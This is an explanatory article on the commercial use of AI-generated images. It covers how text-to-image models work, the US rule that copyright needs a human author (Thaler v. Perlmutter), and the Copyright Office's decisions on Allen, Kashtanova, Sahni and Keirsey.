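# AI-generated images in commercial use: copyright, liability, credit, labelling and aesthetic judgement

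## What is an AI-generated image, and what legal questions does its commercial use raise?

An AI-generated image is a picture whose visible content comes mainly from a generative model, a computer program that makes new images after training on a very large number of existing ones. The user typically writes a short description, called a prompt, and gets a picture back within seconds. An image is AI-assisted when a person makes much of it and uses a model as one tool among several, for example to replace the sky in a photograph. The line between the two is not sharp, but it matters because in nearly every country that has ruled on the point, copyright protects only what a human made.

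Companies use AI-generated images in advertisements, on packaging and book covers, and in online shops. In June 2026, 14% of UK businesses used AI to create visual content, up from about 3% in September 2023, according to the Office for National Statistics (ONS) in *Business insights and impact on the UK economy* (2026). The survey is voluntary, leaves out finance, farming and the public sector, and counts occasional and heavy users alike. Light use is probably common, because the ONS found that among firms with ten or more employees that use any kind of AI, only 10% use it extensively. In the European Union, 9.5% of enterprises generated pictures, video or audio with AI in 2025, according to Eurostat figures in the Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). The two surveys ask different questions, so the difference between their results is weak evidence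 that British firms are ahead.

The Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law* (2025), a briefing for the US Congress, divides the copyright disputes into those over whether anyone can hold copyright in what a model produces and those over whether training or using the model infringes the copyright in other people's work. A company that publishes AI-generated images also has to deal with labelling rules and decide whom to credit.

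### How a text-to-image model makes a picture

A text-to-image model is a neural network, which is a long mathematical function containing billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) illustrates the idea with the function 2x + 5, which has the form ax + b with a = 2 and b = 5. Changing those two numbers changes the output for the same x. Developers start a network with random weights, which produce meaningless output. They then repeatedly run training examples through it, measure how far off each result is, and adjust the weights to reduce the error.

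An image model's training examples are pictures paired with text, usually captions written by a person or another program. Stable Diffusion, a widely used model from Stability AI, trained on a filtered set of two billion such pairs. Many developers collect their pictures from the open web. The industry often calls such pictures "publicly available", but the U.S. Copyright Office warns that this does not mean the owner agreed to their use. Researchers at Cornell instead trained CommonCanvas on about 70 million images that their owners had released under Creative Commons licences, and reported performance comparable to Stable Diffusion 2 with less than 3% of the data.

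What the network learns from these pairs, in the popular method called diffusion, is how to remove noise. Noise here means random speckle, like the static on an untuned television. *Learning an Image Editing Model without Image Editing Pairs* (2025) gives a simple version of the recipe:

noisy image = (1 − t) × clean image + t × noise

When t is 0 the picture is unchanged, and when t is 1 only noise remains. During training, the developer's software picks a picture, a value of t and a fresh patch of noise, mixes them, and gives the network the mixture and the caption. The network predicts the noise that was added. (Some models instead predict the difference between the noise and the picture, which is nearly equivalent.) The software compares the prediction with the true noise and adjusts the network's weights. After enough rounds, the network can take a noisy picture and a caption and estimate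 the noise in the picture.

Generation reverses this process. The software starts with random noise. The network uses the user's prompt to estimate the noise in the image, the software subtracts a little of it, and the cycle repeats until a clean picture is left. Most current systems work on a compressed version of the image and expand it to full size only at the end, as *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) describes.

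The prompt enters at every step. A second network, the text encoder, turns the words into lists of numbers, and the image network consults those numbers each time it estimates the noise. Many systems strengthen the effect with a trick called classifier-free guidance. The network makes two estimates, one with the prompt and one without, and the software exaggerates the difference between them:

final estimate = estimate without prompt + w × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

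A larger w makes the picture match the words more closely. But even with a very large w, the words only steer the picture in a general direction. They do not determine the colour of any particular patch, and much of the composition comes from the random pattern in the starting noise.

That is why one prompt can give many pictures. The U.S. Copyright Office tested this on Google's Gemini in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025). Its prompt asked for a cat in spectacles and a robe, with a pipe and a Sunday newspaper, followed by more than a dozen terms for weather, lens, lighting and finish. The image included the spectacles and the pipe but not the "highly detailed wood" in the prompt, and an unrequested human hand held the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different cat. This was one prompt on one system in early 2025, and models have since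 become better at following instructions. A better model would presumably have included the wood, but it would still have had to supply the cat's breed, colouring and pose, which the prompt doesn't mention.

A random number generator produces the starting noise, and users can make a result repeatable by fixing the seed, the number that starts the generator. Midjourney, a commercial image service, picks a new seed for each image unless the user sets one. According to its documentation, the same seed and prompt produce nearly identical images. They may not match exactly because of small numerical differences between runs. Users also cannot predict what image a seed will produce until they run it.

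Some services rewrite the user's prompt before generating the image. OpenAI's ChatGPT, for example, wrote longer prompts of its own for the image model DALL·E 3, so some of the words that guided the image were not the user's.

Some image models don't use diffusion. They cut pictures into small coded pieces, called tokens, and build a new image by predicting one token after another, much as a chatbot builds a sentence. They don't start from static, but they commonly pick at random among the likeliest next tokens, so the same prompt can still produce different pictures.

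### Starting from a picture, redrawing a region, editing by hand

Instead of starting from a prompt alone, a user can upload a picture, such as a sketch or a product photograph, and have the model rework it. One common approach, which *Region in Context* (2025) describes, adds noise to the picture and then removes the noise by following a text instruction. A little noise leaves the outline and composition in place, while a lot erases most of what the user supplied.

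To make *Rose Enigma*, an image that the U.S. Copyright Office uses as an example, the artist Kris Kashtanova drew a masked face with roses by hand, then uploaded the drawing to a model with a prompt for a photorealistic cyborg woman. The outline of the mask, the position of the nose and mouth, and the arrangement of stems and leaves came from the drawing. The model added the lifelike lips and rosebuds, the lighting and the shadows. In the finished picture, one can point to the parts Kashtanova made and the parts the model made, which is hardly possible with the cat.

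Inpainting uses a model to redraw only part of an image. The software turns the area the user marks into a mask, a grid that records whether to keep or redraw each point. *One Stone with Two Birds* (2025) describes the mask as specifying where the new content goes and the prompt as specifying what it is. The model in *FreeInpaint* (2025) receives the prompt, the mask and the picture with the marked area blanked out, so that the new patch can match its surroundings. In Midjourney's demonstration, the user starts with a lithograph of a trail through a meadow, draws around part of it, changes "trail" to "stream" in the prompt, and chooses among several new versions. The user controls the place and the subject, but the model still determines how the water looks.

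Finally, a person can edit the output in ordinary image software by painting over it, correcting the colours, combining several outputs or adding lettering. Commercial pictures often go through two or three of these stages. A flat image file does not show which stage produced which part, so a designer who may need to prove what was done by hand has a good reason to keep the working files.

### The copyright terms

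Copyright is a set of exclusive rights, chiefly to copy, adapt and publish, that the law grants to the author of a creative work for a limited time. It protects the expression of an idea, meaning the particular lines, colours or words, but not the idea itself. Anyone may paint a cat smoking a pipe, but copying someone else's painting of one may infringe copyright.

Originality is the requirement that a work contain its author's own creative choices. The wording differs between countries, and the American standard is low. In *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that slight creativity is enough but effort alone is not. The author is the person who turns an idea into fixed expression, so ordering a work does not make the customer its author. In *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid*, a US dispute over a commissioned sculpture, the appeals court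 held that a charity's detailed suggestions to the sculptor were only ideas.

Registration is the entry of a copyright claim in an official record. In the United States, copyright begins as soon as the author fixes the work in a lasting form, but owners need a registration, or a formal refusal of one, before they can enforce their rights in court.

A licence is the owner's permission to use a work, usually for stated purposes and often for a fee. Infringement is the use of protected expression, without permission or a legal exception, in a way the law reserves for the owner. A work is in the public domain when its copyright has expired or never existed, and anyone may then copy it.

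### Five parties and one poster

Suppose a drinks company hires an agency to make a poster for a new lemonade. The agency's designer asks an AI image generator for a fox in a striped scarf drinking from a bottle on a pier. The designer picks one of forty versions, has the model redraw the bottle, and adds the headline and logo by hand. The company prints the poster for bus shelters and posts it on a social network. Within a month, a rival puts the same fox on its cans, and an illustrator complains that the fox is the hero of her picture book.

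The agency probably promised the client all rights in the poster, but it can transfer only the rights it has. The designer wrote the headline and arranged the layout, but an AI model generated the fox from a prompt, so the fox may not be protected by copyright. Because its designer used the image service, the agency is also probably the deployer under EU law, meaning the organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority.

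The drinks company is worried about the rival's cans because it may be unable to stop anyone from copying the fox, even though it paid for the poster. It must also answer the illustrator's letter, although nobody on its staff typed the prompt, and find out whether the poster needed a label.

The model provider, the company that runs the image service, may face a different claim. If the picture book was among the training images, the illustrator may object to that copying as well as to the poster, since models can sometimes reproduce training images closely. The provider's terms of service may include an indemnity, a promise to cover a customer's losses when a third party sues. The agency and its client will want to read the indemnity's conditions.

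For the social network, which neither made nor chose the picture, the legal questions are whether it must take the post down once the illustrator complains and whether it must mark the image as AI-generated.

The illustrator, who owns the older work, has to decide whom to pursue and then show that the poster copied her expression. Copyright doesn't protect the idea of a fox in a scarf, but it can protect her fox's particular face, proportions and markings.

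In practice, one firm may fill several of these roles. A small shop may have no agency, only an employee using a free image tool, perhaps without management's knowledge. In mid-2026 the ONS found that 55% of employees and self-employed people in Great Britain used AI for work or study, while 35% of UK businesses with ten or more employees reported using it. The two groups do not match exactly, but the gap suggests that a fair amount of AI use happens without a decision by the firm.

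The drinks company could lose both disputes. If nobody owns copyright in the fox, the company has no copyright to enforce against the rival. The lack of copyright is also no defence against the illustrator, whose rights in her own drawings do not depend on whether a person or a machine made the copy.

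## Must an image have a human author to be protected by copyright?

In the United States, an image must have a human author to be protected by copyright. The leading case is *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, in which the computer scientist Stephen Thaler sued Shira Perlmutter, then head of the U.S. Copyright Office, over a picture that he said no human had made. He lost at every stage from 2019 to 2026. But the courts answered a narrow question, and people still disagree about whether the law should protect such pictures.

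### Thaler's application and the refusals

Thaler built an AI system he called the Creativity Machine. It produced "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", a picture of railway tracks running into a tunnel of leaves and flowers. On his registration form, Thaler named the Creativity Machine as the author and himself as the claimant, because he owned the machine. He added that the machine had made the picture autonomously. A Copyright Office decision quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Copyright in AI-Created Works, Says Copyright Office* gives his application date as 3 November 2018, but the appeals court gave it as 19 May 2019.

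The Office refused in August 2019 because a human being had not created the work. Thaler twice asked it to reconsider. Both times he agreed that the picture lacked "traditional human authorship" but argued that the human authorship requirement was unconstitutional and had no basis in the statute. He also claimed the picture as a work made for hire, under the American rule that treats an employer as the author of what employees create in their jobs. The Office's Review Board issued its final refusal on 14 February 2022. IPWatchdog's *Thaler Loses AI-Authorship Fight at U.S. Copyright Office* (2022) reported that the Board rejected the work-for-hire claim because a machine cannot enter into the contract that the rule requires.

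Thaler sued in June 2022 and changed his account in court, saying that he had given the machine instructions and that it worked only at his direction. Judge Beryl Howell refused to consider this because a court reviewing a federal agency's decision normally looks only at the facts the agency had. Thaler had told the Copyright Office that the machine worked alone. On 18 August 2023 she ruled for the Office and called human authorship "a bedrock requirement of copyright".

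Thaler also claimed ownership through accession, the old property rule that whoever owns a cow owns her calf. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, his later request to the Supreme Court, he argued that the owner of an AI system likewise owns whatever it produces. Howell had already answered that no copyright ever existed in the picture, so no right could pass to Thaler from the machine. The theory would also do little for most businesses. The agency that made the lemonade poster does not own the image model it used. On Thaler's theory, the fox would belong first to the company that runs the model, and the agency would have only the rights that the terms of service gave it.

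### How the appeals court read the statute

The Copyright Act of 1976 protects "original works of authorship" and gives the copyright to the author, but it does not define "author". Judge Patricia Millett interpreted the word in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, her 18 March 2025 opinion for the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Millett (2025) went through the places where the Act mentions authors and considered whether a machine would fit.

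- The author owns the copyright from the moment of creation, and a machine cannot own property.
- Copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. A machine has no life in that sense.
- After an author's death, a widow, widower, child or grandchild can exercise the right to cancel certain earlier transfers. Machines have no heirs.
- An owner who transfers a copyright must sign a document. A machine has no signature and no legal capacity to give one.
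- Joint authors must intend to merge their contributions into one work, and machines "lack minds and do not intend anything".

Millett added that the Act refers to an author's nationality and home country. Where it mentions machines, it treats them as tools that somebody owns, maintains and repairs.

Her argument depends on these provisions taken together, and she did not claim that any one of them settles the matter. She accepted that an author need not have children, and that married women in the nineteenth century were authors even though the law barred them from owning their copyrights. The second concession is hard to reconcile with her first point, that an entity unable to own property cannot be an author under the Act.

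She also relied on history. The Copyright Office adopted the human authorship requirement in writing in 1973, three years before Congress passed the Act, and a commission that Congress had set up reported in 1978 that a computer was "an inert instrument", like a camera or a typewriter. This history is good evidence of what Congress meant by "author" in 1976, but the commission's description fits current image models poorly. The commission wrote that a computer does only what a person directs it to do, whereas Gemini put a human hand on the cat's newspaper without being directed to.

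Thaler's best textual argument is that the Act already provides for authors with no lifespan or heirs. Corporations have been authors of works made for hire for over a century, and the Act gives their works a fixed term of 95 years from publication or 120 from creation, whichever ends first. Millett replied that the Act says an employer "is considered the author", which she read as transferring to the employer the rights in something a human employee made. That seems the better reading, because the Act defines a work made for hire by the employee who prepares it or the written agreement that commissions it, and both start with a person.

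Millett did not decide whether the Constitution, as well as the statute, requires a human author. If only the statute does, Congress could remove the requirement by an ordinary vote. She also did not decide whether Thaler himself could be the author because he built and used the machine, since he had given up that argument before the Copyright Office. Finally, she left open how much a person must contribute. *Allen v. Perlmutter*, a lawsuit over a picture that Jason Allen developed with more than 600 prompts, raises that question directly.

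### What the Supreme Court's refusal means

Thaler asked the appeals court to reconsider, and on 12 May 2025 it declined. No judge on the full court requested a vote, according to the order in the D.C. Circuit's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). He then petitioned the Supreme Court, which chooses nearly all of its cases and hears one only if at least four of the nine justices want to. On 2 March 2026 it declined to hear his case, without comment.

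When the Supreme Court refuses to hear a case, it does not rule on the merits. The justices may think the lower court was right, that the question is too narrow, or that the lower courts should work on it longer, and they rarely say which. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (2026) defended the decision but also gave the justices reasons not to take the case. It argued that no other appeals court had disagreed and that Thaler's own form had reduced the case to whether a machine can be listed as an author. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, concludes that the Court agreed with the government, but the order shows only that fewer than four justices wanted to hear the case.

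The D.C. Circuit's ruling therefore stands. It binds the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., but judges elsewhere don't have to follow it. This makes little practical difference to applicants, because the Copyright Office applies the same rule nationwide.

### The older cases on photographs, posters and a monkey

Both sides relied on *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony* (1884). Napoleon Sarony, a celebrity photographer, had taken a portrait of Oscar Wilde in 1882, and a printing company copied it. The company's defence assumed that the camera, not Sarony, had made the image, according to the copyright blog The Illusion of More. The Supreme Court ruled that the photograph was Sarony's "intellectual invention" because he had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and draperies, arranged the light and drawn out the expression.

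Thaler correctly concludes from this that copyright adapts to new machines. But Sarony won because of what he did before the camera captured the scene, and the Court contrasted his work with a "merely mechanical" use of the device. An applicant who says he made no creative contribution cannot rely on the same grounds.

Thaler's stronger argument is that copyright already protects lucky results. Courts have protected photographs whose main merit was that somebody stood in the right place at the right time. In 1951 one appeals court suggested that a copyist whose hand slipped at a clap of thunder could adopt the accidental variation and claim copyright in it. Thaler argues that he would own every snapshot he took at random, so it is arbitrary to demand more control from people who use AI. The government replied that nobody in the photography cases he cited had named the camera as the author.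 That reply defeats Thaler's application, but it doesn't settle whether a designer who picks one lucky fox image out of forty is more like a photographer or a customer choosing from a catalogue.

In *Bleistein v. Donaldson Lithographing Co.* (1903), a printer that had copied a competitor's circus posters argued that advertisements did not deserve copyright. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes disagreed. He called judging the worth of pictures "a dangerous undertaking for persons trained only to the law", and doubted that Goya's etchings or Manet's paintings would have been sure of protection when people first saw them. Since then, advertisements have had the same claim to copyright as fine art.

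Thaler reads Holmes's opinion in *Bleistein* as forbidding officials to judge how somebody made a picture. He also cites *Star Athletica v. Varsity Brands* (2017), in which the Supreme Court held that a designer's methods were irrelevant. But that case was about separating decoration from a useful object, and the government's lawyers answered that it has no bearing on who counts as an author. *Bleistein* doesn't support him either, because a rule against ranking human artists doesn't show that a picture can be protected without one. The U.S. Copyright Office (2023) was not ranking the picture, since it argued in the trial court that the creativity of the picture's visual elements was irrelevant. Holmes himself found originality in the artist's personality, which belongs to one person alone.

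In *Naruto v. Slater* (2018), an animal-rights group sued in the name of Naruto, a crested macaque that had photographed himself with David Slater's camera. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, held that animals cannot sue under the Copyright Act, partly because words such as "widow" and "children" imply humans. It did not rule on whether the photographs had a copyright, so the case settles less than people often suppose. The same court's decision in *Urantia Foundation v. Maaherra* (1997) is more relevant. It concerned a book that its publishers attributed to celestial beings. The court upheld the copyright, but only because people had chosen the questions to ask and arranged the answers. It also observed that the statute does not expressly require "human" authorship, a line UCLA School of Law (2023) quoted in comments to the Copyright Office.

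### Should the law protect images that no human made?

The case for protection starts from the purpose of American copyright law, which is to benefit the public by encouraging new works. Thaler argues that if anyone may freely copy AI-generated works, people lose the financial reason to make and distribute them, and investment in AI suffers. IPWatchdog's *Professors Press SCOTUS to Affirm Copyright Protection for AI-Created Works* (2025) describes a supporting brief in which the law professors Shlomit Yanisky-Ravid and Lawrence Lessig, with other academics, warned that denying these works copyright threatens American creativity and economic growth.

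Millett answered that machines do not respond to economic incentives, a point the Copyright Office had made in the trial court, as JD Supra reports. That alone does not answer Thaler, whose argument is about the people who build, run and pay for the machines. She added, more convincingly, that those people can still own what they create with a machine's help. The incentive therefore disappears only where they contribute no authorship of their own.

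Millett quotes the Supreme Court's explanation that copyright encourages works "that others might reproduce more cheaply". An illustrator may spend a week drawing a fox that a rival can copy in a second, and without copyright she might not draw it. A generated fox takes seconds to make, so a rival who may not copy it can generate another almost as easily. Copyright may therefore matter little for the generated picture, because there is very little investment in it to protect.

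Thaler's own petition also weakens his claim. He says that without copyright there would be no incentive "whatsoever" to use such tools, yet he also says that AI-generated works became mainstream between his application and 2025. The Office refused to register purely machine-made work throughout those years. The growth makes "whatsoever" hard to believe, though it doesn't prove that copyright would add nothing, because some users may have wrongly assumed that they owned their pictures. The petition's evidence on investment is a consultancy forecast that AI could add $4.4 trillion a year to corporate profits, which concerns AI of every kind and not copyright in pictures.

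The argument that copyright should protect spending on distribution is stronger. The drinks company may have spent almost nothing on making the fox and a great deal on bus shelter advertisements, and copyright would stop a rival from benefiting from that spending by putting the fox on its own cans. But the company can already improve its position by having a designer draw the fox, and it is not obvious that the public gains from granting a 95-year right in a picture that took ten seconds to make.

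Opponents of protection also fear a flood of claims. Two conservative groups, Phyllis Schlafly Eagles and the Eagle Forum Education & Legal Defense Fund, asked the Supreme Court to take Thaler's case and rule against him. According to IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler’s Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image*, they argued that a mass of AI copyrights would chill speech because creators would face large damages for infringing them. The danger is real, but copyright law limits it. An artist who independently draws a similar fox has not infringed, because copyright forbids only copying, and an American owner must apply for registration before suing. Still, a company that generated a million fox images could search the web for near matches and send threatening letters, and many recipients would pay rather than hire a lawyer.

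The U.S. Copyright Office also heard concerns that a surge of AI output would weaken people's incentive to create. Refusing copyright to AI images gives a client who wants exclusive rights a reason to hire an illustrator, but it also lets everyone use those images for free, which makes them even cheaper competition for illustrators. Theory alone isn't enough to determine which effect is larger. Blaszczyk, in *Posthuman Copyright*, notes that leading scholars compare theories of copyright, including the incentive theory, to articles of faith.

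The Office received more than 10,000 comments in its inquiry on AI, about half of them on whether AI output can have copyright. The vast majority of those commenters thought that existing law was adequate and that it did not protect wholly machine-made material. The commenters were not a random sample, but their agreement is striking in a field where so much else is disputed. In January 2025 the Office advised against changing the law. Congress could still extend copyright to such material, as the British Parliament did for computer-generated works in 1988, but an American statute of that kind would raise the constitutional question that Millett left open.

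## How much human work is enough for copyright in the United States?

According to the U.S. Copyright Office, a person who only writes prompts has no copyright in the resulting image, however many prompts they write. A person who supplies a drawing, arranges generated pieces or edits the result can have copyright in that contribution, but not in what the model made. By the end of May 2026, no court had ruled on whether the Office is right. Thaler's case left the question open, but two other applicants, Jason Allen and Ankit Sahni, have sued over pictures they say they made with AI as a tool.

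### Why prompts are not enough

The U.S. Copyright Office's January 2025 report set no minimum number of hours, prompts or edits for copyright. An examiner has to decide whether a person determined how the parts of a picture look.

Some uses of AI raise no doubt about copyright. A photographer who uses AI software to remove a stranger from a beach scene keeps the copyright in her photograph, because she took it and used the software only to edit it.

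The Copyright Office treats a prompt as a set of ideas, like a customer's brief to an illustrator. A long, original prompt might have its own copyright as a piece of writing, but that copyright would cover the words and not the picture. To be the author of the picture, the user would have to control how the system turns the words into lines and colours. The Office concluded that current systems don't give users that control, because the pictures can differ from what users ask for and the same prompt can produce very different pictures.

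In the cat example, the prompt specified the subject and the general look, such as a centred shot, fog and soft light. Copyright leaves any illustrator free to use those ideas. The model determined nearly everything else, including the cat's facial expression and whatever it wore under the robe. If an illustrator had drawn this cat and a rival had copied it, a court would look for the copying mainly in those details, because copyright normally protects them.

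A user could specify more of the picture by asking for a ginger Persian cat with one paw raised, but even that prompt fits an enormous number of pictures. The Copyright Office accepts that a very detailed prompt may contain expression the user wants to see in the picture, but it says the words still don't control how the system carries them out. The Office limited its conclusion to the technology generally available in early 2025, so it could change its view if prompts come to give users much finer control.

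Repeated prompting does not help either. In a passage that The National Law Review quotes, the Office compares it to "re-rolling" dice. Each attempt gives the user another picture to choose from, but no more control over any of them. The hours spent don't count, since *Feist* ruled out effort as a ground for copyright.

### Three contributions that can count

Copyright can protect a person's own picture if viewers can still see it in the AI-generated result. The US Copyright Office registered *Rose Enigma*, Kashtanova's image of a masked face with roses, on this basis. The registration covers the parts of the hand drawing that survive in the finished image and excludes what the model added. An artist who sets an image tool to add so much noise that the sketch disappears may therefore have nothing left to claim.

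Selecting and arranging generated images can also be enough for copyright. The editor of a poetry anthology can own copyright in the choice and order of the poems without owning any of the poems, and the Copyright Office treats a person who combines generated images the same way. Picking one image out of forty probably doesn't qualify, because a single image is not a combination.

A person can also modify the model's output by hand or by inpainting. The Office looked at Midjourney's inpainting tool and concluded that such tools can let a user control which elements appear and where. It did not say how many changes are enough. Examiners have to apply the usual American test of slight creativity case by case.

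### How the Office decided four applications

| Work and applicant | What the person did | What the software did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Zarya of the Dawn*, Kris Kashtanova | Wrote a comic book, chose and arranged its pictures, retouched a few | Midjourney generated the pictures | February 2023: registration for the text and arrangement only |
| *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, Jason Allen | Entered prompts at least 624 times, chose one picture, retouched it | Midjourney generated the picture and Gigapixel AI enlarged it | September 2023: final refusal |
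| *SURYAST*, Ankit Sahni | Took a photograph, chose a painting as the style and set the strength of the effect | RAGHAV, an AI painting app, restyled the photograph | December 2023: final refusal |
| *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, Kent Keirsey | Marked regions of an image and chose among new fillings, about 35 times | Invoke's software generated the visible content | January 2025: registration for selection, coordination and arrangement |

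Kashtanova first registered the 18-page *Zarya* without mentioning Midjourney. The Office then noticed Kashtanova's public statements about using it, as JD Supra reports, and replaced the registration with a narrower one. Its letter, which The Volokh Conspiracy reproduces, accepts that Kashtanova wrote the text and selected and arranged the words and pictures, but denies protection to the pictures themselves. *Zarya of the Dawn Expands Copyright Standards for AI-Generated Art* quotes the Office's reason, that Midjourney users don't have enough control to be the "master mind" behind the images. Kashtanova had also retouched the heroine's mouth. The Office thought this change was too slight to count, but it did not rule out protection for larger edits.

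Allen did far more prompting on a single picture. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Second Request for Reconsideration for Refusal to Register Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* (2023), the final decision of its Review Board, describes his method. He began with a general description of the subject and added a second one to combine two ideas. Then came terms for genre, tone, realism, colour, composition and period, and a phrase of his own he had found would make an image "pop". He withheld the exact prompts as confidential, so the Board had only his account of them.

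The Board decided that Allen's sole contribution to the Midjourney image was the text he typed in. It accepted that prompting can be creative, but not that it forms the picture. It compared Allen to an artist who planted a "living garden" in a Chicago park and lost a copyright claim in 2011 (*Kelley v. Chicago Park District*) because he did not control the form the garden took. The comparison is imperfect, since a garden keeps changing while Allen's image is fixed.

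Allen also argued that fair use allowed him to register the whole work because he had transformed the Midjourney image, which he called mere raw material. Fair use excuses some copying of other people's work, but it doesn't make the copier the author of what he copied.

Allen's work in Photoshop gave him a better claim. He erased a crack in the floor, a deformed tower and two dark marks, filled the gaps with a tool that generates matching content, and then used brushes, blurring and sharpening. The Office had earlier accepted these edits as original. The Board left the question open because the filling tool needs little or no input from the user, and because the Office doesn't normally register touch-ups such as sharpening or balancing colours. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) says that Allen could probably have registered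 his own contributions if he had excluded the machine-made material, which he refused to do.

Sahni's case looks stronger because he began with his own photograph of a sunset over a building. According to CIPPIC, a Canadian law clinic, he gave the RAGHAV app the photograph, Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* and a number that set how much of the painting's style to apply. He argued to the Review Board that the app was only an assistive tool, that the result contained enough human work, and that it was not a derivative work because it was not substantially similar to the photograph (Ballard Spahr, 2023).

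A derivative work is a new version of an earlier one, and its copyright covers only what the new version adds. The Office treated *SURYAST* as a derivative of the photograph, so it looked for human authorship in the added colours, brushstrokes and swirling sky, and found that the app had determined them. Sahni had chosen the style and its strength, but a style is an idea that anyone may use. He presumably still owns the copyright in the photograph.

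Sahni's third argument also hurts him now. To avoid the derivative-work rule, he told the Office that the picture did not closely resemble his photograph. But under the 2025 report, an artist's own input is protected only if people can perceive it in the output. If the photograph is hard to recognise in the picture, Sahni has little to claim based on it. If it is easy to recognise, his earlier argument was wrong.

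The American Cheese registration is harder to interpret. The picture shows a woman's fragmented face with a slice of melting cheese on her head. Keirsey had a commercial interest in the outcome because he runs Invoke, which sells image-generation software. He generated a starting image, then repeatedly marked a region, had the model fill it and kept the version he wanted. The Office refused his first application but approved the work after he documented the process, including with a time-lapse recording.

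Keirsey succeeded with about 35 edits where Allen had failed with more than 600 prompts, partly because Keirsey claimed only his selection and arrangement, while Allen claimed the whole picture. They also worked differently. Each of Allen's prompts produced a new picture, and he eventually cropped one panel out of a set of four. Keirsey decided where each new piece went and kept the rest of the image in place, so a viewer of the recording could see his decisions accumulate. Keirsey's registration is fair evidence that the Office will accept inpainting, but weak evidence of how much inpainting a judge would require, because a registration certificate contains very little reasoning and no court has tested this one.

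### Photographers, dice and drips of paint

Critics think the Office asks more of AI users than of other artists. Allen compared Midjourney to a camera when he asked the court to rule for him in August 2025, according to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*. IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) summarises his complaint as a double standard, in which photographers get copyright even when chance helps them or the camera does something unexpected, while AI users must show precise control.

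The government replies that Allen communicated ideas and Midjourney made the expressive choices. A photographer's choices do affect the picture more directly. If she steps to the left, the laws of optics determine how everything in the frame shifts, whereas the effect of changing a word in Allen's prompt depended on the model. But Thaler had a point about random snapshots, where the photographer chooses only the moment, the place and roughly the direction, and few people would deny her the copyright. If that is enough, it is not obvious why hundreds of deliberate revisions should not count.

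The National Law Review mentions Jackson Pollock, who dripped and flung paint and worked the accidents into his pictures. The Copyright Office answered that Pollock chose the colours, the number of layers and the placement of each addition, and moved his own body to apply them. It added that the question is how much control the person has, and that the result need not be predictable. This is a good answer to the Pollock comparison, but it also means that to refuse Allen, the Office has to show that he didn't control what Midjourney produced, not merely that he couldn't foresee it.

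The dice comparison is less convincing. It fits someone who submits the same prompt fifty times and picks a favourite, but Allen says he worked differently. According to The Illusion of More's *USCO Issues 2nd Report on Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that his prompts were deliberate steps towards a picture he already had in mind. *Copyright Office denies Jason Allen was author of Theatre D'Opera image* (2023) makes a similar point about Zarya, stressing that Kashtanova used hundreds of prompts to develop one consistent character across 24 images with different scenery. It appeared on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, the blog of Edward Lee, a law professor who filed a brief supporting Allen.

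Kashtanova got the same character 24 times, which would not happen by chance. The prompts clearly had a strong influence on the pictures, even allowing for the many that Kashtanova must have thrown away. The Copyright Office doesn't deny this influence, and its Review Board quoted the statement in Midjourney's own documentation that prompts "influence" the output. The dispute is over whether a person who can reliably get a certain type of face has determined how the face is drawn. Similarly, a novelist who describes a heroine well enough for ten illustrators to draw recognisably the same woman has strongly influenced the drawings without drawing any of them.

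A person who directs a human artist closely enough may become a joint author. The law firm Perkins Coie says the Office never clearly explains why someone who directs an AI system to the same degree could not be an author too. *Lindsay v. R.M.S. Titanic* (1999) helps Allen because a federal court in New York accepted that a film-maker could be the author of footage of the wreck that other people had shot, if he had controlled the lighting, camera angles and similar details so closely that the film matched his vision.

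Allen would need to show something like that. This is difficult because he has not disclosed his prompts, so nobody can compare what he asked for with what he got. An applicant who had saved every prompt, a sketch of the intended picture and the intermediate results would have a better chance of persuading a court.

The opposite worry is that Allen simply found a picture he liked. The Office's report describes a user's final choice as accepting the system's interpretation. The Illusion of More calls this authorship by adoption and compares it to claiming copyright in a found work. Allen's side can point to the court's 1951 remark that a copyist startled by thunder may adopt the resulting accident as his own. But that case concerned engravers who had worked their plates by hand, so the accident would have been one slip in a picture that a person had otherwise made, whereas Allen would be adopting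 most of his picture.

Critics also object that the Office has a blanket rule and only pretends to judge each case on its facts. IP & Media Law Updates reports their criticism that any AI involvement in the expressive elements defeats registration. That goes too far, because the Office had registered hundreds of works that included AI-generated material by January 2025, and the government's lawyers counted thousands a year later. But those registrations presumably cover only the human parts, and the Office does have something close to a blanket rule on prompts. It says that no prompt alone gives enough control with current technology. Applying that rule to everyone is reasonable if it is true of every current system, but if some systems now follow detailed instructions much more closely than others, a fair examiner would have to ask which one the applicant used.

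On the available facts, the Office has the stronger argument about Allen's picture. He has shown that he put in a lot of effort and had some influence on the image, but has offered very little evidence of which visible features he determined. The Office's position would be weaker against an artist who could show a detailed plan and a result that matched it.

### The two lawsuits and what a win would change

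Allen sued in the federal trial court in Colorado in September 2024. According to the Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter*, he asked for judgment without a trial on 25 August 2025, and Lee filed his brief on 3 September. The government answered on 16 January 2026 with its own request for judgment. Both requests then needed only a decision from Judge William Martinez. Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) still described the case as pending on 28 May 2026, and Law360 lists no ruling.

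Sahni sued through his company, Suryast U.S. Enterprises LLC, in the federal trial court for the Central District of California on 8 May 2026, according to PetaPixel's *Artist Sues Copyright Office Over its Refusal to Register His AI-Enhanced Photo* (2026). Briefing in Allen's case had ended about three months earlier, so Allen will probably get a ruling first.

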